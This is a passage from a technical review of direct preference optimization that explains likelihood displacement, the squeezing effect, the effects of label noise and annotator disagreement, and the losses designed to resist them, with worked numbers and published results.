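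Here g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and C is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when a parameter change that raises one log-probability also raises the other.

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the winner's gradient and 9 for the loser's. If the inner product is 2, the winner's log-probability rises by 2C and the loser's falls by 7C. If the inner product is 5, the winner's log-probability falls by C and the loser's by 4C, so the margin still grows. If the lengths are swapped and the inner product is 5, both responses become more probable, which is a problem if the goal was to suppress the loser. Yuan and colleagues often found that the loser's gradient was longer, which can make both fall.

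Shared wording is one reason for a large inner product. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) had noticed in *Smaug* that winners became less probable when paired responses differed by only a few words. For example, the winner might be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the loser the same sentence with "negative". Training pushes the winner's words up and the loser's down. These pushes cancel before the differing word, where the contexts are identical, and "positive" becomes more probable at that word. After it, each shared word is pushed up in the winner's context and down in the loser's, which is very similar. If the model is less sure of those words after the wrong sentiment, as Pal and colleagues assume, the downward push is stronger and the shared ending becomes less probable in both sentences.

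Yuan and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, a very small early language model. The preferred response's log-probability rose during training when each response was a single word, but fell when both responses ended with the same words after the sentiment. The longer this shared ending was, the further it fell.

The preferred response can become less likely even when the two responses share no wording. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, where each response was a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred response's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

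| Model | Preference | Winner's probability | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training can make the preferred response less likely because of how a model picks each token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Anything the tokens share, such as negation, cancels out of that difference.

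In a toy version, each word has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how common the word is as a short answer. Suppose "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1, −1) and "Yes" is (1, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so a step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2 units and that of "Yes" by 4. If "Yes" is already probable enough, the larger rise in its score makes "No" less likely.

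Yuan and colleagues prove that training should make a single-token preferred response more likely, but their proof assumes that the hidden embeddings are fixed and only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues allow the embeddings to change, as happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the winner and the loser. Then

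$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and strongly negative if they have nothing in common. It can be positive when the dispreferred response is longer, because that response then contributes more terms.

To test whether CHES scores predict displacement, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each subset. Ranking the subsets by displacement gave the same order as ranking them by score. Preferred responses became more likely in the low-scoring subsets and much less likely in the high-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure of similarity, didn't predict displacement. So *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*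 (2026) rightly notes that several papers attribute displacement to similar pairs but define similarity differently.

This may help explain why DPO gained much less than APO-zero from the CLAIR pairs, in which the preferred response is a revision of the rejected one.

### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) found another mechanism, the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, which converts a model's token scores into probabilities. A step of size η that lowers one token's log-probability also raises every other token's score by η times its own current probability, so tokens that are already likely gain the most.

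Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with η = 1. The new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.10, mostly from the two untargeted tokens. If training pushes down the 0.70 token instead, the other three all gain. Rejected responses written by other models tend to be improbable under the model in training, so off-policy data should cause more of this squeezing toward the most likely token than on-policy data.

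In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response partly offsets this squeezing. At the first token where the two responses differ, the upward push and the downward push on the rejected response act on the same distribution, so their squeezing terms cancel exactly. Later tokens have different contexts, so the terms cancel only partly.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses. Every kind they tracked became less probable during DPO, and the lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the preferred response, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely token. The sum over all positions rose, on average, from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A string of individually likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer, and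 Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why over-trained models repeat phrases.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that also take images as input, and attributes it to dispreferred responses that the model already rejects easily. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids sharp regions.

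### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

The clearest example of harm comes from a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses each from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs.

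On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained nothing about being helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The label in these pairs ranks one refusal above another, much like ranking "No" above "Never", and the model can satisfy that ranking by making both less likely. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

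### Remedies in the loss

DPO-Positive, the objective Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty that applies only when the winner is less probable than under the reference model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give the formula, which in terms of the log-ratios ρ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

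If the winner's log-ratio is positive, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. If it is negative, the loss pushes the winner up 1 + λ times as hard as it pushes the loser down. In the example where both responses fall, setting λ = 5 changes the margin from +0.161 to −0.186 and raises the loss to 0.790, which is higher than before training.

The more common remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π_θ(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. In the same example, halving the winner's probability raises the SFT term by 0.693λ and lowers the DPO term by 0.077, so the total loss increases for any λ above 0.11. CPO and ORPO already include such a term. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts, winners became more probable with CPO, DPO-Positive and two other objectives that reward the winner directly, while both responses became less probable with DPO.

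Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) changes which responses are used to compare the model with the reference. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, into two parts. One part raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins. The other ignores the labels and keeps the model close to the reference on every possible response. Ordinary DPO evaluates this second part only on the labelled pair, where it no longer constrains the absolute probabilities.

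Summing over every response is impossible, so PRO treats all unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus that of the labelled responses. The version for preference pairs then adds a tie between the hyper response and each labelled response. For responses of ordinary length, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models, so its score is practically zero. With one pair per prompt, the loss is then, up to a constant factor,

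$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO-P}}\approx-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)+\frac{2(1-\eta)}{\eta}\big[T(s_w)+T(s_l)\big]$$

$$T(s)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s)$$

Here s is a response's DPO score, and η, now a setting between 0 and 1, controls the weight on the labelled responses. T is smallest at s = 0, so the loss now penalises lowering both scores together. With η = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best log-ratios for a single pair are about +5.3 and −5.3, close to Cal-DPO's targets of +5 and −5.

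Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and chose the best β for each objective. PRO scored higher than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (20.2% vs. 18.4%) and on IFEval (29.0% vs. 19.2%). NCA and KTO reached about 26% on IFEval but scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. PRO and DPO scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three other tests with known answers.

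Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty in DPO's derivation. The resulting objective, SquaredPO, divides each response's DPO score by the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, so the effective β grows rapidly as a response becomes less likely. With β = 0.01 and the preferred response's probability unchanged, a pair has almost no effect on the model once the log of this ratio for the rejected response falls to −5.5. DPO still gives that pair a weight of 0.49.

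After one epoch of training on Reddit summaries, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and the SquaredPO model won 50.8%. After four epochs, DPO's win rate was 34.7% and SquaredPO's was 51.0%, so SquaredPO prevented damage from long training without making the model noticeably better. The preferred responses still became less likely with SquaredPO, but the drop was smaller than with DPO. A larger β would also make DPO's gradient fade sooner, but the comparison doesn't show whether that would have prevented the damage too.

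### Remedies in the data

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues also tried keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term and training on the full data prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Staying within that limit means discarding at least 85% of the pairs, though most of the discarded pairs compared two responses of the same kind and so contained little information about when to refuse.

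Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer improbable when DPO pushed them down. This made the model slightly worse at first, and it won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary SFT model. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it beat the other model in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

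Pang and colleagues compared several remedies on UltraFeedback, starting from the same Llama 3 8B model after SFT:

| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO, 90% of pairs kept by CHES score | 8.1% |
| DPO, 50% of pairs kept by CHES score | 6.2% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% |

Every earlier remedy did worse than plain DPO. This doesn't show that the remedies fail in general, because the comparison uses one judged benchmark and Pang and colleagues report no tuning of the remedies' own settings. A plausible explanation is that UltraFeedback's preferred responses are poor ones to imitate, so a loss shouldn't try to keep their probability high. Further SFT on those responses alone lowered the score from 3.7% to 0.3%.

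Pang and colleagues' own method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs with a clear difference in rating, then SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining pairs. It lost its lead when they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest to imitate errors in the ratings. Its score dropped to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO.

### When a fall matters

Some of the fall in the winners' probability is mathematically expected. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO should make winners less likely. If SFT has taught the reference model to write responses like the winners, the winners resemble random samples from it. For such samples, the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and each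 is the winner in half of the data. Any move away from 50–50 lowers the winners' average log-probability, and a move to 73–27 lowers it by 0.12.

A falling score for the preferred response in a training log may not indicate displacement. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take images, the preferred response's score under DPO rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's score reached −25. At +2, the preferred response was still more probable than before training.

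Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to equally good answers, as when Llama replaced "Yes" with "yes". It is desirable when the model already writes better responses than the preferred ones, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down for this case. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether making preferred responses more likely improves a model. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third pairwise objective, at six settings each, and had a reward model compare the responses with those of other assistants. Quality rose and then fell as the preferred responses became more likely. A slightly lower probability went with more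 varied output and better responses to new prompts, though higher probabilities did help the models recall facts.

The danger is greatest when few responses are acceptable, as with refusals of unsafe requests. Mathematics should be similar, because most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists several papers in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning, but results vary. In Pang and colleagues' tests, DPO lowered the GSM8K score of a model based on Mistral 7B from 38.5% after SFT to 30.5%, but raised the score of one based on Llama 3 8B from 47.5% to 52.5%.

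Since the preferred response's probability can't distinguish these cases, Shi and colleagues recommend watching the model's ten most likely next tokens. As preferred responses become less likely, these tokens' probabilities usually become more even at first. If they start to become uneven again, probability is concentrating on tokens outside the preferred responses. If the ten tokens' combined probability shrinks, the output is becoming more random, and the model may start switching languages mid-answer.

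## What do wrong and inconsistent labels do to training?

In the examples of likelihood displacement, every label was assumed to be correct. In real datasets, many labels are wrong or would differ if someone else labelled the pair. Researchers call both problems label noise, but it has several causes that affect training differently.

### Where label noise comes from

Random flips happen when an annotator clicks the wrong button or doesn't read the responses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model the labels that chatbot users give when shown two answers side by side. Users know best what they wanted, but nobody checks their labels. In the model, a user picks response A with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of the population that prefers A and η is the user's attentiveness. A user with η = 0 picks either response with equal probability. If such users supplied 40%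 of the labels, about 20% of all labels would be random flips.

Other labeling errors occur mostly in pairs whose responses have similar rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 0.2 is still preferred 45% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates less certain annotators by raising a temperature, which shrinks the differences between rewards. This flips the labels of many close pairs but few clear ones.

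Annotators also disagree because they want different things. If one person likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones, they may choose opposite responses without either making a mistake.

### How common it is

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates, which measure how often labels differ from a more trusted reference. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of conversations. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts the pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, excluding pairs where every preference was slight or a tie.

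| Dataset | Source of labels | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | crowd workers | wrong labels | 19–37% |
| HH-RLHF | human annotators | wrong labels | 25–30% |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | language model | wrong labels | 22% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | reward model | wrong labels | 26.3% |
| MultiPref | four people per pair | pairs with opposed preferences | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | three to five people per pair | pairs with opposed preferences | 24% |

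The last two rows aren't comparable with the others. If four annotators each mislabeled 12% of pairs independently, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. So careless errors alone could in principle explain MultiPref's 39%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the disputed pairs and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, while factual or other errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. These causes are the researchers' own judgments, as they didn't ask the annotators why they disagreed. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

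### How a wrong label acts on the gradient

Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the direction of DPO's gradient and changes its size. If the model gives the truly better response a margin of m, a correct label has weight σ(−m) and a flipped label has weight σ(m), which is eᵐ times as large. Wrong labels therefore get more weight than correct ones once the model has learned the right ranking.

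For many similar pairs, of which a share ε have flipped labels, the average push towards the better response is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon-\sigma(m)$$

With 20% of labels flipped, this gives:

| Margin of the better response | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
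| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |

When one label in five is flipped, training increases the margin up to 1.39 and reduces it beyond that. The model still ranks the responses correctly, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. With unlimited data, random flips would only make it less confident.

Errors on close pairs also do little harm in theory. If they are modeled by dividing all reward differences by a temperature T, the labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model with smaller rewards, and DPO has the same optimum as if β were T times as large.

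Real data are limited and most pairs have a single label, so the model can lower its loss by memorising quirks of the flipped pairs, which then affect its other responses. The weight doesn't prevent this, because margin-based losses treat mislabelled and difficult pairs alike, as Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Learning Where It Matters*.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because they don't average out. If tired annotators tend to choose the shorter answer, for example, the model learns to write short answers. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated preferences that depend on a known direction in a space of features, then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. The direction that DPO learned was off by an average of about 22 degrees when the flips were random, and about 34 degrees when they depended on a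 feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the error was about 9 degrees in both settings.

### What happens as the flip rate rises

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments with DPO and noisy labels, using T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. After SFT, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and grouped them into four pairs. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones, and used them both to label the pairs and to compare the trained model with the SFT model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions helpfully.

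They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels in three ways. Random noise flipped every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model with a temperature, so errors fell mostly on pairs with similar rewards. Gaussian noise added a random error to each response's reward before comparing the two, as an inaccurate reward model might.

At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model still beat the SFT model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but won less than half the time with completely random labels. A larger β generally didn't help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse.

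At equal noise rates, Gao and colleagues' three types of noise did about the same damage. None of the types favored a particular kind of response, so the finding doesn't cover annotators with a shared bias and doesn't necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues' simulation.

In later experiments with larger models, the damage also accelerated as more labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. Its win rate against a model trained with DPO on the unaltered labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most 1.8 points, much smaller than the decline. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports a marked decline for DPO in safety training as the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%.

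The flip rates in these later experiments understate the total noise, because the original labels already contain errors. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the share of wrong labels to 35%.

### When training tolerates noise

Im and Li's analysis explains why wrong labels sometimes do little harm. It covers losses that depend only on β times the gap between the two log-ratios, including DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which has zero gradient once the margin exceeds 1. The analysis doesn't cover SimPO, ORPO or pointwise losses such as KTO.

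In this simplified setting, each response is a single token, and the prompts fall into two equal groups with opposite correct answers. The model's internal representations of each group cluster around a direction on a sphere. Training lasts a limited number of steps, so the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Many earlier analyses instead assume that training runs until the loss is close to its minimum.

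Under these assumptions, if the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model makes almost no ranking errors on new pairs, even with many flipped labels. The bound on the error shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions and doesn't grow with the flip rate ε, as long as

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of pairs, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. More data or tighter clusters move the limit closer to 50%. When the clusters are loose or close together, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. By that formula, a 20% flip rate multiplies the required data by about 2.8, and a 40% rate multiplies it by 25.

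Im and Li tested the effect of flipped labels by training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B to choose between two answers to statements about AI behavior. They raised the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50% and averaged ten runs at each level. Accuracy held up longer for statements that the model's representations separated well. For poorly separated statements, it soon began to fall almost linearly towards chance. Among three Llama models, the instruction-tuned 8B separated the answers best and was the most robust to flipped labels, while the 3B was the worst on both.

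These tests measure how well a model ranks answers rather than how well it writes them. That may be why a range of flip rates did no harm in these tests, while Luo and colleagues' win rates were already lower when 10% of labels were flipped. UltraFeedback's long responses are also unlikely to separate as neatly as opposite answers to a short statement.

### Which objectives lose least

The shapes of the losses suggest a ranking by sensitivity to wrong labels. Suppose training has given a flipped pair a margin of −3 under its wrong label. IPO's weight for the pair is then seven times its starting value because its squared error has no ceiling, though IPO's target usually keeps margins from growing that far. DPO's weight is 1.9 times its starting value, and SLiC's is unchanged. APO-zero's weight falls to 0.6 times its starting value if the two responses have scores of −1.5 and 1.5, and KTO's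 weight also shrinks.

Statisticians call a loss redescending if an outlier's influence falls to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) found that none of the existing DPO variants it analysed had this property.

Experiments haven't confirmed that order. DPO, IPO and SLiC followed similar curves in Im and Li's tests, perhaps because short training keeps margins small, and the losses behave alike at small margins. *SeaPO* (2025) reports that DPO was more sensitive than KTO to pairs in which both responses may be correct. DPO's average score fluctuated after training on such data, while KTO's rose slightly. This supports the claim that KTO is robust, but the pairs tested were uninformative rather than flipped.

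SimPO has no such protection. When Cho, Kim and Kim trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, flipping 20% of the labels lowered SimPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.1% to 25.1%, below the 26.8% that DPO scored with the original labels. They didn't report DPO's score with flipped labels in that setting, so it is unclear which method's score falls less. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), SimPO's average over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 20%.

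### Disagreement is a different failure

More labels per pair can fix random errors, because a majority vote converges on the right answer if fewer than half the labels are wrong. But when annotators have opposing preferences, extra labels only measure the split more precisely. Training still has to combine those preferences, and DPO can do this in a way that favors a response few people want.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary:

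| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, because two of the three types slightly prefer it to the length they like least. The labels don't show how strongly the third type dislikes it. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO favors responses in order of their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. DPO therefore favors the medium summary even though every annotator answered honestly.

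The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. They prefer to maximise the average reward across types, but they prove that nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons. RLHF with a single reward model has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

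A loss that receives one binary label per pair can't separate disagreement from error. If 70% of labels favor response A over response B, the other 30% could be mistakes by people who prefer A or accurate labels from people who prefer B. In both cases, the average DPO loss at margin m is −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m), which is minimized at m ≈ 0.85. If the pair is labeled only once, the loss doesn't include the 70/30 split.

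An even split between responses A and B could mean that every annotator is guessing, that half always choose A and half always choose B, or that everyone sees a tie but has to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no method can tell these cases apart using only anonymous binary labels. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting differences, because annotators who are guessing contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while annotators with firm opposed tastes contradict only each other. Allowing annotators to abstain or declare a tie reveals the forced choices.

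Few datasets contain the information needed to tell labeling mistakes from differences in taste. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels. But those labels come from different people who each judged a pair once, so a lone dissent could still be either a mistake or an unusual taste.

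## Do corrected losses and cleaner data protect against noise?

Developers who can't tell which labels are wrong can estimate how many are and adjust the loss to account for them. They can also look for suspect pairs and give them less weight or remove them.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, with ε below 50%. Write m for the DPO margin and L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the losses for both orders of the pair:

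$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

The gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε, where m is the margin and σ(−m) is DPO's weight. It reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.386 for ε = 0.2. Above that value the loss reduces the margin, so no single label can make it arbitrarily large.

cDPO limits the model's confidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. When 20% of labels are wrong, plain DPO already settles at an average margin of 1.39 on pairs with a clear winner. cDPO with ε = 0.2 applies the same discount again, and the best average margin falls to 0.75.

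Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that cDPO is an upper bound on the exact loss for noisy labels, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. The exact loss never exceeds −log ε, so a label to which the model assigns very low probability has little effect on the gradient. cDPO lacks this protection. At a margin of −3 with ε = 0.2, the exact loss has a gradient weight of 0.12, compared with 0.75 for cDPO and 0.95 for DPO.

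Their own loss, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a margin of 0.5, DPO's loss on a correct label is 0.474. With ε = 0.2, rDPO's loss is 0.307 on a correct label and 1.141 on a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, rDPO's average loss is 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 = 0.474, the same as DPO's loss on clean data. The average gradient also matches the clean one. However, rDPO has higher variance, and by Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in Im and Li's analysis.

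The correction works on average but can fail on a single pair. rDPO's gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below 0.33 for ε = 0.2. As the margin grows, L(m) approaches zero while L(−m), which the loss subtracts, keeps growing. The loss therefore falls without limit, reaching −3.3 at a margin of 10 for the same ε. In theory, flipped labels on similar pairs counteract this. But a model that can memorise its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening every margin in the direction of its label, even when that label is flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees assume bounded margins, which rules this out.

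### When the assumed rate is wrong

In practice, developers have to guess ε. The table shows what happens when the true flip rate is 20%, for pairs that careful annotators would all agree on.

| Assumed ε | cDPO's best average margin | rDPO's best average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | infinite, as with clean labels |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | infinite, and the push never fades |

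Underestimating the label noise rate does little harm with either loss. Overestimating it makes cDPO learn smaller margins, but gives rDPO a constant push towards larger ones, even when the loss is averaged over unlimited data.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on movie reviews, training GPT-2 Large to continue them in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They removed pairs with similar rewards and flipped 40% of the remaining labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, it was 0.90 with SLiC, 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with IPO. These conditions suit rDPO, because the flips were uniform and training made fewer than two passes over the data, which left little time to memorise the flipped labels.

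They also trained on the real labels of HH-RLHF, trying values from 0.1 to 0.4 for ε, the assumed share of wrong labels. The best was 0.1, although published estimates put the actual share at 25–30%. They chose it by accuracy on held-out labels, which presumably contain errors too. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%.

### Discounting suspect pairs

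cDPO and rDPO apply the same correction to every label. Other losses use the model's own ranking to decide which labels to trust. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, a "distributionally robust" version of DPO with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

Dr. DPO's gradient multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), where m is the pair's margin, and divides by the average of that quantity over the batch. With β′ = 1 and a batch of nine pairs at a margin of 1 and one at −5, the outlier gets a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.99 under DPO. With only one pair in the batch, Dr. DPO is the same as DPO.

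Distributional robustness usually means minimizing the loss under the worst plausible reweighting of the data. Dr. DPO's formula instead uses the most favorable reweighting, with a penalty for moving far from the original data. This makes sense for label noise, because the worst reweighting would concentrate on pairs whose preference labels are flipped.

Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replaces the KL divergence underlying DPO's loss with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. This multiplies a flipped pair's influence by σ(m)^γ, where γ is a setting and γ = 0 gives DPO, so the influence approaches zero as the label becomes less plausible under the model. The paper lists Dr. DPO among the losses that lack this property, but by the formula above, that is true only if every pair in the batch is equally implausible. In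 a mostly correct batch, Dr. DPO discounts a flipped pair by the same factor, with γ = 1/β′.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong and flag the likely ones, without a clean dataset for comparison. It assumes that a correct model would give almost no probability to a flipped label. That is reasonable when one response is clearly better but not when the two are close, so the method should find blatant errors more reliably than errors on close pairs. Removing the labels it flagged in HH-RLHF improved the results of several training methods.

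*ROPO* (2024) alternates between training and filtering. Its loss weakens the gradients of pairs the model is uncertain about, and its filter removes pairs with a high training loss. *ROPO* then uses rejection sampling, which generates candidate responses and keeps only suitable ones, to recover information from the discarded prompts.

All three methods depend on the model learning the right ranking first. When training starts, every margin is zero, so all labels look equally plausible. If most annotators share a bias, the model may learn the bias and then discount the labels that contradict it.

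### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a loss that guards against errors in the preferences alone. DPO-PRO needs a probability q that one response is better than the other, such as the share of annotators who chose it. For each pair, it finds the worst probability p within a limited distance of q:

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$$

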